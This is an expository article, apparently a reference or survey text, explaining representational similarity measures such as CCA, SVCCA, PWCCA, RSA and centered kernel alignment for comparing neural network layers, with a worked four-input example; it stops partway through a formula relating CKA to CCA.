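# Representational similarity measures for comparing neural networks

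## What is compared when two networks are compared by their activations

An artificial neural network passes each input through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the previous layer. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, from random starting values until the network performs its task. Two networks that start from different random weights often perform a task about equally well but end up with quite different weights, which raises the question of whether they process their inputs in the same way.

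Representational similarity measures score how alike the activations of two neural networks are. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, records the activations of one layer in each, and computes a single score from the two recordings. The layers may also come from one network at two stages of training, or from networks of different design. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists studies that used such scores to track learning, to examine the effects of width and depth, and to compare supervised with unsupervised training. The scores are easy to compute, but it is much less clear what they mean, especially whether a high score shows that two networks work in the same way.

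### Why weights and single units do not line up

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights, so comparing their weights directly can make equivalent networks look different. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the tables of weights. The output stays the same for every input because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and random starting weights make them all equally likely, so unit 7 of one network has no special relation to unit 7 of another.

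Other changes to the weights cancel out too. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe one for networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, describe another in transformers, the design behind most language models. Two of the weight matrices in a transformer's attention layers, the query and key matrices, affect the result only through their product, so transforming one has no effect if the other is transformed to compensate. A large distance between two sets of weights may therefore reflect different computations or only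 different weights for the same computation. If the networks differ in width (units per layer) or depth (number of layers), their weights cannot be compared one by one.

Activations make it possible to look for units in different networks that respond alike. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random start. All four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of the test images correctly. The researchers then correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another and paired them up. In the first layer, many units had a near-perfect counterpart, with correlations of nearly 1, but others had no good match, and the worst pairs correlated at about 0.3. Requiring every unit to have its own partner made some pairs much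 worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units to cover what another covers with five, which leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. If so, the networks share a space that several units cover together, and the comparison has to include the whole layer.

### The representation matrix

Researchers call the activations of one layer on a chosen set of inputs a *representation*. For n inputs and p units, these activations form an n × p *representation matrix* X. Row i holds the layer's response to input i, and column k holds the activations of unit k over all the inputs. If two networks receive the same inputs in the same order, row i corresponds to the same input in both matrices, but the columns have no such correspondence and may differ in number.

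The choice of inputs helps define what is compared, because the same layer has a different activation matrix for each set of inputs. In machine learning, a row usually stands for one input, such as an image. In neuroscience, it often stands for an experimental condition averaged over trials. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much the choice can matter by comparing 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. The difference in score they set out to measure was 0.0545. Using different vowel categories, while keeping their number fixed, changed that difference by 0.146 on average.

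Researchers usually subtract each column's mean before comparing activations. This *column centering* removes a unit's constant offset, which carries no information about how inputs differ. For example, a unit with activations (8, 8, 2, 2) has a mean of 5, so its centered activations are (3, 3, −3, −3).

That centered unit comes from a small example where one can compute every measure by hand. The example has four inputs and two patterns over them: f = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the first two inputs from the last two, and g = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates the odd-numbered inputs from the even-numbered ones. Network A has the units 3f and g, and network B has the units f and 3g.

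| Input | A, unit 1 (3f) | A, unit 2 (g) | B, unit 1 (f) | B, unit 2 (3g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Both layers encode the same two facts about each input and nothing else, but with opposite emphasis. A unit's *variance*, the mean of its squared activations after centering, measures this emphasis by how widely the unit's activations spread over the inputs. In A the variances are 9 and 1, so f accounts for 90 per cent of the total, whereas in B, g accounts for 90 per cent.

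Trained networks rarely represent each fact with a single unit of its own, so the same analysis must also apply to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. A layer's *principal components* are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them across inputs. The first principal component is unit 1 in A and unit 2 in B.

The *singular value decomposition* finds all the components at once. It splits a layer into separate patterns over the inputs, each with a strength. It is written X = UΣVᵀ, where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. The columns of V are the principal components, the columns of U are the matching patterns over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, are the strengths. Network A has the pattern f/2 with strength 6 and g/2 with strength 2, and network B has the same patterns with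 the strengths swapped. Squaring a strength and dividing by the number of inputs gives the variance of that component, here 36/4 = 9 and 4/4 = 1.

Finally, the *Gram matrix* K = XXᵀ measures how alike the layer's responses are for each pair of inputs. Its entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of the two responses, the sum of their unit-by-unit products. Because the sum runs over all the units, their order does not matter, and layers of 512 and 768 units give Gram matrices of the same size, n by n. A's Gram matrix is 9ffᵀ + ggᵀ, with first row (10, 8, −8, −10), so input 1 resembles input 2. B's is ffᵀ + 9ggᵀ, with first row (10, −8, 8, −10), so input 1 resembles input 3. Plotted as points, the four inputs form a 6 by 2 rectangle in both networks, but inputs 2 and 3 swap corners.

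Canonical correlation analysis gives this pair a perfect score and centered kernel alignment gives it a low one, because only centered kernel alignment takes into account how strongly each network represents each feature. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a measure should do this, since networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, and a measure that ignores scale cannot tell a match in the large components from a match in the small ones. However, a strongly represented feature is not necessarily an important one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It classified new inputs perfectly by either feature, but the simple feature explained over 50 per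 cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the complex one only about 5 per cent.

### Representation, function and mechanism

Two networks can be similar in their activations, their outputs, or their mechanisms. *Functional similarity* is agreement between outputs or task performance. It is easier to measure than representational similarity because outputs have fixed meanings. For example, column 3 of a classifier's output stands for the same class in both networks. A network's *mechanism* is the features, units and connections through which it computes its output.

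Two networks can produce the same outputs from different representations. Both example networks output f + g if network A weights its two units by 1/3 and 1 and network B weights them by 1 and 1/3. Braun and colleagues work out this freedom in full for linear networks with one hidden layer, which multiply the input by one weight matrix and the result by a second. Inserting any invertible matrix after the first weight matrix and its inverse before the second changes the hidden activations but not the output, so the hidden representations of a set of items can be made to trace the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set.

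Training probably does not produce the full range of representations that could solve a task. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear solutions most robust to random noise in the weights all share one Gram matrix, which the training data determine. They think ordinary training's tendency towards small weights could have a similar effect. So trained networks may well have similar representations because training favours robust solutions, as well as because they share a task.

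Equal representations do not guarantee equal outputs either. If two copies of network A have different final weights, so that one outputs f and the other g, their hidden layers are identical but their answers differ on inputs 2 and 3. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity, but it defines functional similarity differently. There, the term refers to what a later predictor *could* extract from a layer, which is the same for both copies, whereas Braun and colleagues use it for what the network does output. Klabunde and colleagues describe one firm inference from function to representation: if two networks clearly differ in their outputs and the final layer cannot explain the difference, their representations must differ somewhere. Agreement in outputs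 is weaker evidence that representations are similar, because the test inputs may have been easy.

Two networks can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms, and comparing their activations may not reveal the difference. For example, a network can determine whether exactly one of two switches is on by detecting "at least one" and subtracting "both", or by detecting "only the first" and "only the second" and adding them. Lampinen and colleagues note that different solutions to this problem produce different similarity structures in the hidden layer, so a representational score could detect a difference in mechanism here that the outputs don't show. In other cases it could not because, as Lin and colleagues point out, different computations in earlier layers may produce similar geometry. A representation matrix contains a layer's activations, but not the steps that produced them or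 which part of them later layers use.

Networks that share a mechanism do not always get a high similarity score. Networks A and B with output f + g have the same two features, one per unit, and add them in the same way, but any measure sensitive to how strongly each network emphasizes each feature will rate them as rather different. Networks that share only part of their mechanism can also produce different outputs, as the two copies of A do.

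*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) states that the standard measures were never meant to show that two networks have equivalent mechanisms or circuits, but people have read them that way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why comparisons of primate vision with deep networks have produced contradictory findings. The neuroscientist Alex Williams is more hopeful in *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter. In the 1960s, biologists found that species with a thicker inner kidney region produce more concentrated urine. The correlation mattered because it helped confirm a mechanism that explained it, and Williams wants similarity scores to be used in the same way, to point researchers toward mechanisms.

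### How the measures came into use

The idea of comparing networks by their activations began as a reply in a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of a network's internal states lies in their positions relative to one another. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could ever determine whether two networks' spaces of states were alike. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* with a procedure that computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs within each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. The procedure, which they described at greater length in a 2000 journal article, does not depend on how many units each network has or what those units mean.

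The method was tested on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five colour names. Networks with the same input encoding but different random initial weights gave correlations above 0.87. Across three different encodings, the correlations still exceeded 0.8. Two of the encodings had input patterns that already correlated at nearly 1, so the result is less striking for them, but the third correlated with them at only about 0.6 before training.

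Neuroscientists arrived at much the same idea because it was difficult to match the units of a model to the channels of a brain recording. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed describing each system by a table of dissimilarities between its responses to pairs of stimuli, and comparing the tables.

Work on deep networks first returned to comparing individual units, in the matching experiments of 2015. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) then treated a layer as the space spanned by its units and used canonical correlation to find directions that two layers share. In its toy example, the units of two networks looked quite different, but the paired directions were nearly identical up to sign. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues went back to comparisons between inputs with centered kernel alignment, which The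 Transmitter article calls the de facto standard in machine learning.

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues sorts more than thirty measures into six families. According to the paper on the *ReSi* benchmark (2024), which tests 24 measures, researchers often proposed new ones ad hoc, without thoroughly comparing them with existing ones. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages. These included 12 versions of centered kernel alignment, which gave widely different scores for the same two datasets, so the name of a measure does not always specify how a reported score was calculated.

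## Canonical correlation analysis, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, is a statistical method that finds the weighted combinations of one set of variables that correlate most strongly with weighted combinations of another. When researchers compare networks, the variables are the units of two layers, one per network, so CCA finds pairs of directions, one from each layer, whose activations rise and fall together over the inputs. SVCCA (2017) and PWCCA (2018) keep this procedure but change how much each pair of directions counts towards the score.

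### How CCA works

Let X and Y be centered representation matrices for the same n inputs, with p₁ units in X and at least as many in Y. For weight vectors w and v, Xw and Yv are linear combinations of the units in each layer, with one value per input. The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest correlation between Xw and Yv over all choices of w and v. The second, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between new combinations that are uncorrelated with the ones already chosen. This continues until there are p₁ correlations, each between 0 and 1, in decreasing order. The chosen combinations are called *canonical variables*.

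There is no need to search for the weights. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive them from one singular value decomposition. In the notation used here, the computation has four steps:

1. Whiten each representation: Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and likewise Q_Y. Whitening mixes and rescales the units so that the new columns are uncorrelated and all have length 1.
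2. Form the cross-covariance of the whitened representations, M = Q_XᵀQ_Y. Each entry is the correlation between one whitened column of X and one of Y.
3. Take the singular values of M. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.
4. Average them, or average their squares, to get a single score.

In the running example, network A has the units 3f and g, with lengths 6 and 2, and network B has the units f and 3g, with lengths 2 and 6. Whitening turns both pairs into f/2 and g/2. The whitened matrices are therefore identical, M is the identity matrix, and both canonical correlations are 1. CCA gives the networks a perfect score even though f is larger in A and g is larger in B.

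The same thing happens whenever an invertible linear transformation turns one layer into the other. Weighted sums of the units produce the same set of patterns over the inputs before and after the transformation, so the two whitened matrices can differ only by a rotation or reflection. This does not change the singular values of M. If the mean CCA score is 1, every unit in the smaller layer is therefore an exact weighted sum of units in the other layer, on the inputs tested.

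For a partial match, let network C have the units f and 3h, where h = (1, −1, −1, 1) separates inputs 1 and 4 from inputs 2 and 3. A and C share only f, since h is uncorrelated with both f and g. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

Kornblith and colleagues use both the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation. The two are equal when every correlation is 0 or 1, as they are here, but a correlation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A squared correlation is the share of one variable's variance that the other can predict.

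Whitening is also CCA's main weakness. If A's second unit were 0.001g instead of g, whitening would scale it up a thousand times more and the score would not change. A direction that contains only a trace of noise therefore counts as much as the largest direction in the layer. CCA is also numerically unstable when a layer has such directions, because whitening amplifies small disturbances to them. SVCCA and PWCCA are attempts to deal with this.

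### SVCCA: dropping the small directions first

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) removes low-variance directions before it applies CCA. Raghu and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to each layer, keep enough of the largest principal components to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and run CCA on these components. The score is the mean of the resulting correlations.

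The SVCCA paper justifies dropping low-variance directions before CCA with a hypothetical example. A layer of 50 dimensions is compared with two layers of 200 dimensions each. Both larger layers contain the 50 shared dimensions, but the other 150 are noise in one layer and useful in the other. CCA returns the same correlations for both comparisons. If the noise is small, dropping low-variance directions would leave about 50 dimensions in the noisy layer and 200 in the useful one. The score would still not distinguish them, because it is the mean of the smaller layer's 50 correlations, which is 1 in both comparisons with or without the extra step.

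The main experiment in the SVCCA paper tested whether the directions that SVCCA ranks highest matter to the network. The researchers trained two convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and used SVCCA to find the top directions for corresponding layers. They then restricted a layer's output to its top directions, without retraining, and measured accuracy. In a layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Matching this accuracy with individual units took far more of them, whether the researchers chose units at random or picked the most active ones.

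A follow-up test showed that these directions do not correspond to single units. Raghu and colleagues compared keeping the top 20 directions with keeping only the 100 units most closely related to them. Accuracy was lower with the 100 units, so they concluded that each direction was spread over five or more units on average.

These experiments are good evidence that a small part of a layer, shared by two networks, is enough for the task. They are weaker support for the SVCCA score, because it averages over all the directions kept to explain 99 per cent of the variance. If a layer keeps many more than 25 directions, most of the average comes from directions that the task hardly needs.

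### The threshold can decide the score

In the running example, the SVCCA score jumps from 0 to 1 as the variance threshold passes 90 per cent. At 99 per cent, both networks keep both directions and SVCCA gives 1, as CCA does. At 85 per cent, each network keeps only its largest direction, which holds 90 per cent of the variance. A keeps f and B keeps g, which are uncorrelated, so the score is 0.

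The example is extreme, but the effect also appears in trained networks. Batch normalization, a common operation between layers, rescales each unit separately, which does not affect CCA. Raghu and colleagues found that SVCCA scores between a layer and its batch-normalized version were slightly below 1, because the rescaling changes which directions make up the 99 per cent. They describe SVCCA as invariant to affine transformations (an invertible linear transformation plus a constant shift), but Kornblith and colleagues point out that this holds only if the transformation leaves the retained directions the same. Klabunde and colleagues list SVCCA as invariant only to orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling and shifts.

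Even the rule for applying the threshold is ambiguous. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to 99 per cent of the variance, which means adding up squared singular values, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values themselves. Network A has singular values of 6 and 2, so its largest direction holds 90 per cent by the first rule and 75 per cent by the second. With the appendix formula, an 85 per cent threshold would keep both directions in each network, and the score would be 1 instead of 0. A reported SVCCA score is hard to interpret without both the threshold and the rule. Trying other thresholds may not help. Kornblith and colleagues tried values from 50 to 99 per cent, and none revealed the layer structure of a small convolutional network.

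A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image, so its output has a height, a width and one channel per filter. When comparing the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each position as an extra input, which leaves one column per channel. Because positions in different layers do not correspond, they compare different layers by treating every combination of position and channel as a separate unit.

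This second approach produces very large matrices. To reduce the computation, they apply a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which amounts to a rotation and so leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. They proved that the covariance matrix then splits into small blocks, one for each frequency, if the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the layers below use only convolution and pooling that wrap around at the image's edges. They roughly estimate that this reduces the computation for a layer with 32 by 32 positions by a factor of about 30,000. In their comparisons of convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues used the simpler method of averaging each channel over all positions.

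### PWCCA: weighting the correlations

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer. Morcos and colleagues proposed it because they thought an unweighted mean would usually underestimate similarity, since there was evidence that networks do not need all of a layer's dimensions.

They first studied how the correlations develop during training by comparing a layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end. They did this for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for recurrent networks, which process text word by word, trained on two collections of text. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the networks' performance had levelled off.

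They then compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and identified the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the worst-matched ones quickly became uncorrelated with the layer at other times. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise, but they inferred this from timing and did not test whether removing those directions hurt performance.

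The weights come from the canonical variables. Let h_i be the i-th canonical variable of X, scaled to length 1, and let x_j be the activations of unit j over all inputs. Then

α̃_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|, α_i = α̃_i / Σ_k α̃_k, PWCCA = Σ_i α_i ρ_i

where ⟨h_i, x_j⟩ is the dot product of the two patterns. The weight is large if the units of X contain a lot of the pattern h_i.

Every correlation between networks A and B is 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1. PWCCA, like CCA, therefore does not detect the difference in emphasis between A and B. The weights affect the result only when the correlations differ.

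The weights do matter for A and C, which share only f. In A, f has weight 6 and g has weight 2, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75. If the weights come from C instead, f has weight 2 and h has weight 6, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. PWCCA is not symmetric, because the weights come from only one of the two networks. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and Kornblith and colleagues deal with it by adding the scores for the two directions.

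Rotating the units of the layer that supplies the weights also changes PWCCA, whereas it leaves most other measures unchanged. Each weight is a sum of absolute values, which depends on the choice of axes. For example, the absolute values of the coordinates of (1, 0) sum to 1, but after a 45-degree rotation they sum to about 1.41.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic data with a known shared signal. They built a representation of 200 units and 2,000 data points, in which between 20 and 199 dimensions held the signal and the rest held weaker random noise. The second representation contained a rotated copy of the signal and fresh noise. A good score should stay high however many noise dimensions there are, because the signal is always fully shared. With 20 signal dimensions, the plain mean correlation would be only 0.1 if the noise were perfectly uncorrelated. In the test,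 the plain mean fell sharply as the share of noise grew, PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA was in between.

The test's design favours PWCCA because the noise was weaker than the signal. Morcos and colleagues defend this as typical of neural networks, noting that removing small weights compresses them effectively. But low-variance directions are not always noise, as the low-variance feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network showed. If two representations differed in such a feature, PWCCA would give the difference little weight.

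Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use a different version of the formula in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They define the weight as the sum of the absolute values of the canonical variable itself over all inputs, and attribute this definition to the original implementation. With canonical variables of length 1, this definition gives f/2 and g/2 equal weights, so the score for A and C would be 0.5 instead of 0.75.

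### How these measures relate to linear regression

Another way to compare layers is to predict each unit of X from all the units of Y by linear regression and report R², the fraction of X's total variance that the predictions explain. Kornblith and colleagues proved that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in the PWCCA formula gives exactly R², and that R² equals the mean squared canonical correlation if X is whitened before the regression.

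All three measures therefore start from the same canonical correlations and differ mainly in the weights. Mean CCA counts every direction equally, regression weights each direction by its variance in the layer being predicted, and PWCCA uses a similar but less steep weighting. The example networks show the effect:

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent of variance | 1 | 0.5 |
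| SVCCA, 85 per cent of variance | 0 | 0 |
| PWCCA, weights from A | 1 | 0.75 |
| PWCCA, weights from the other network | 1 | 0.25 |
| Regression, predicting A | 1 | 0.9 |
| Regression, predicting the other network | 1 | 0.1 |

A and C share one pattern out of two, and their similarity scores range from 0 to 0.9. All of these scores are correct because each measures something different. For example, C predicts 90 per cent of A's variance because the shared pattern dominates A.

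Kornblith and colleagues also describe canonical ridge, a version of CCA with a penalty on each layer, which connects these measures. With no penalties, it gives the mean squared canonical correlation. With suitable normalization in each case, it approaches linear regression as the penalty on one layer goes to infinity, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) as both penalties do. They did not recommend it for exploring networks because the penalties have to be chosen, and doing so by testing predictions on held-out data takes a lot of computation and depends on the sample size.

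### Use in 2025 and 2026

SVCCA is still in use, often alongside CKA. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) reports both for the layers of transformers during training and treats them as complementary. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses SVCCA to compare language models through sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It applies SVCCA to the autoencoders' weights rather than to activations, so the score measures how well two sets of learned features align.

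*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations, where z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The transformation spreads out high correlations, turning 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 into about 0.55, 1.47 and 2.65. Near-perfect matches therefore dominate the score, which also grows with the number of directions kept because it is a sum. A correlation of exactly 1, as in the comparison of A and B, would make the score infinite unless the calculation caps it.

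*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) describes CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA as foundational and says that measures based on nearest neighbours have more recently become widely used. The *ReSi* benchmark found CCA-based measures weaker overall than those based on alignment, similarity matrices or neighbours. According to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks trained from different random starts because it matches them more reliably.

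*Erased, but Not Gone* nevertheless uses SVCCA to check its CKA results. The paper studies *unlearning*, which means making a trained model forget part of its training data, and compares the unlearned models with one retrained without that data. The two measures gave similar profiles across the layers, but the unlearned models looked closer to the retrained one under SVCCA than under CKA. The choice of measure can therefore affect how successful the forgetting appears.

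Two further cautions apply beyond the CCA family. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that recording only some of a layer's units predictably distorts both SVCCA and CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that SVCCA scores between vision and language models rose as the models grew, but the trend disappeared once they corrected for the scores the same models get when the input pairings are shuffled.

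## Centered kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis

CCA gives networks A and B a perfect score because whitening discards their only difference, the emphasis on f and g. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) keep that information. Both first measure how similar a network's responses to each pair of inputs are, then compare these measurements between networks. The measurements for each network form a table with one row and one column per input, so the networks' units don't need to be matched. *Representational geometry* states that matching the recording channels of two brain regions generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

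A and B group the four inputs differently, so comparing their tables will reveal a difference. How large it looks depends on the variant used, and those described below give this pair of layers scores from −0.50 to 0.91.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA correlates two tables of pairwise dissimilarities, as Laakso and Cottrell's procedure already did. For two network layers, the steps are:

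1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations.
2. In each network, compute a dissimilarity between the responses to every pair of inputs. The result is a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, which is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal.
3. List the entries above the diagonal, n(n − 1)/2 of them for n inputs, and correlate the two lists.
4. Estimate the uncertainty of the score, usually by repeating the calculation on resampled inputs.

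Step 2 requires a choice of dissimilarity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists three popular ones. The correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two responses, computed across units, so it ignores the overall level and strength of a response. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two responses. The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a rescaling that evens out the noise in the recording channels.

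Early RSA studies mostly used the correlation distance. According to van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the standard choices are now squared Euclidean, Mahalanobis and cross-validated distances. Noise makes any two measured responses look further apart than they are, and cross-validation removes this bias by combining independent measurements of the same responses. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, which relates brain regions to model layers, still uses the correlation distance and compares the resulting matrices using Pearson correlation. Repeating its main analyses with Spearman correlation and with CKA gave consistent results.

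Step 3 requires a choice of correlation. Pearson correlation assumes that the dissimilarities in one system are a linear function of those in the other. Nili and colleagues doubt this for brain data, because a scanner may distort distances nonlinearly, and they recommend comparing only the rank order. They usually use Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. If a model predicts many equal dissimilarities, they prefer Kendall's τ_A, which counts how often two lists put a pair of values in the same order. Distortion is less of a concern when comparing two artificial networks, because researchers can measure their activations exactly.

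In the running example, the squared Euclidean distances and their ranks are:

| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, squared distance | 4 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| B, squared distance | 36 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| A, rank | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B, rank | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The Pearson correlation first subtracts the mean of each list, 26.67, so the values 4, 36 and 40 become −22.67, 9.33 and 13.33. The product of the deviations is −22.67 × 9.33 = −211.6 for each of the four pairs of inputs on which A and B differ, and 13.33² = 177.8 for each of the other two, for a total of −490.7. The squared deviations in each list add up to 1,557.3, so the correlation is −490.7/1,557.3 ≈ −0.32.

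For the Spearman correlation, the mean rank is 3.5 and the deviations are −2, 0 and 2. The four differing pairs now contribute −2 × 0 = 0 each, and the other two contribute 4 each. The squared deviations in each ranking sum to 16, so the correlation is 8/16 = 0.50.

The sign changes because ranks discard the size of the gaps between distances. The distances 36 and 40 are almost equal, so the Pearson correlation mainly reflects the pairs that are 4 apart in one network and 36 apart in the other. After ranking, 36 is as far from 40 as it is from 4, so the diagonals of the rectangle, which are the longest distances in both networks, have more influence. Kendall's τ_A is 0.27, because 8 of the 15 comparisons between distances have the same order in both networks and 4 have the opposite order. Using plain Euclidean distances changes the Pearson score to −0.38 and leaves the rank correlations unchanged.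 With the correlation distance, the score is −0.50.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares the two Gram matrices directly. Kornblith and colleagues start from the simplest way to do so, which is to multiply the matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and add up the products. If two inputs have a large dot product in both networks, they add a lot to the sum. The same sum has a second form:

Σ_ij (XXᵀ)_ij (YYᵀ)_ij = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

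Here the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of all its squared entries. The first step is the definition of matrix multiplication, applied to symmetric matrices. The second moves the last factor to the front, which never changes a trace. The last step holds because, for any matrix M, the diagonal entries of MᵀM are the sums of squares of M's columns.

Each entry of the matrix YᵀX is the dot product, over all inputs, of the activations of two units, one from each network. If the columns are centered, dividing an entry by n − 1 gives the covariance of the two units. Comparing how two networks relate pairs of inputs therefore amounts to summing the squared covariances over all such pairs of units, without having to match units between the networks.

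This sum, divided by (n − 1)², is a special case of the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. The general version replaces the dot product with any *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two responses and behaves like a dot product in some, possibly much larger, space. If K and L are the tables of kernel values for the two networks, then

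HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², with H = I − 11ᵀ/n

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a table of ones. Multiplying by H on both sides makes every row and column add up to zero. If the kernel is the dot product and the columns of X already have mean zero, this changes nothing.

HSIC grows when the activations grow, so CKA divides it by the value that each network gets when compared with itself:

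CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

For the dot product, the factors of (n − 1)² cancel and the formula becomes

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F/(‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Researchers can use whichever form takes less computation. With 10,000 inputs and layers of 512 units, YᵀX has about 262,000 entries and each Gram matrix has 100 million.

The dot products between A's units and B's units are 3f·f = 12, 3f·3g = 0, g·f = 0 and g·3g = 12, so the numerator, the sum of their squares, is 144 + 144 = 288. Within A, the dot products are 36 for unit 1 with itself, 4 for unit 2 with itself and 0 between them, so ‖XᵀX‖²_F = 36² + 4² = 1,312. B has the same value. Linear CKA is therefore 288/1,312 ≈ 0.22.

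The CKA score lies between 0 and 1 because its numerator is a sum of squares and the normalisation keeps it from exceeding 1. Rotating the units of either layer leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, and isotropic scaling cancels in the fraction, so neither changes the score. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the same reasoning covers every measure that compares such matrices, since a transformation that does not change the matrices cannot change the score.

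Kornblith and colleagues note that centered kernel alignment with a dot-product kernel equals the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced the centered kernel version in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) to choose kernels for classifiers by measuring how closely each one matched the labels. An earlier version of the score had no centering, and they show with an example that this can understate the match. All points labeled −1 share one position and all points labeled +1 share another, so position determines the label perfectly. Their kernel adds 1 to every dot product, as an extra unit with a constant activation of 1 would. Without centering, the kernel's alignment with the labels is only 0.71 when the two labels are equally common, whereas with centering it is 1 whatever the proportions of the two labels.

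Cortes and colleagues then checked on five datasets whether kernels with higher alignment gave better predictions. Centered alignment had a correlation of at least 0.94 with accuracy on all five. Uncentered alignment did nearly as well on four, but its correlation on the fifth was −0.45.

### How variance weights the score

Rewriting linear CKA in terms of principal components shows what it adds to CCA. Let u_i be the pattern over the inputs that belongs to the i-th component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λ_i be its squared singular value, which is n times the variance along that component. Let v_j and μ_j be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

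linear CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i·v_j)²/(√(Σ_i λ_i²) √(Σ_j μ_j²))

mean squared CCA = Σ_i Σ_j (u_i·v_j)²/p₁

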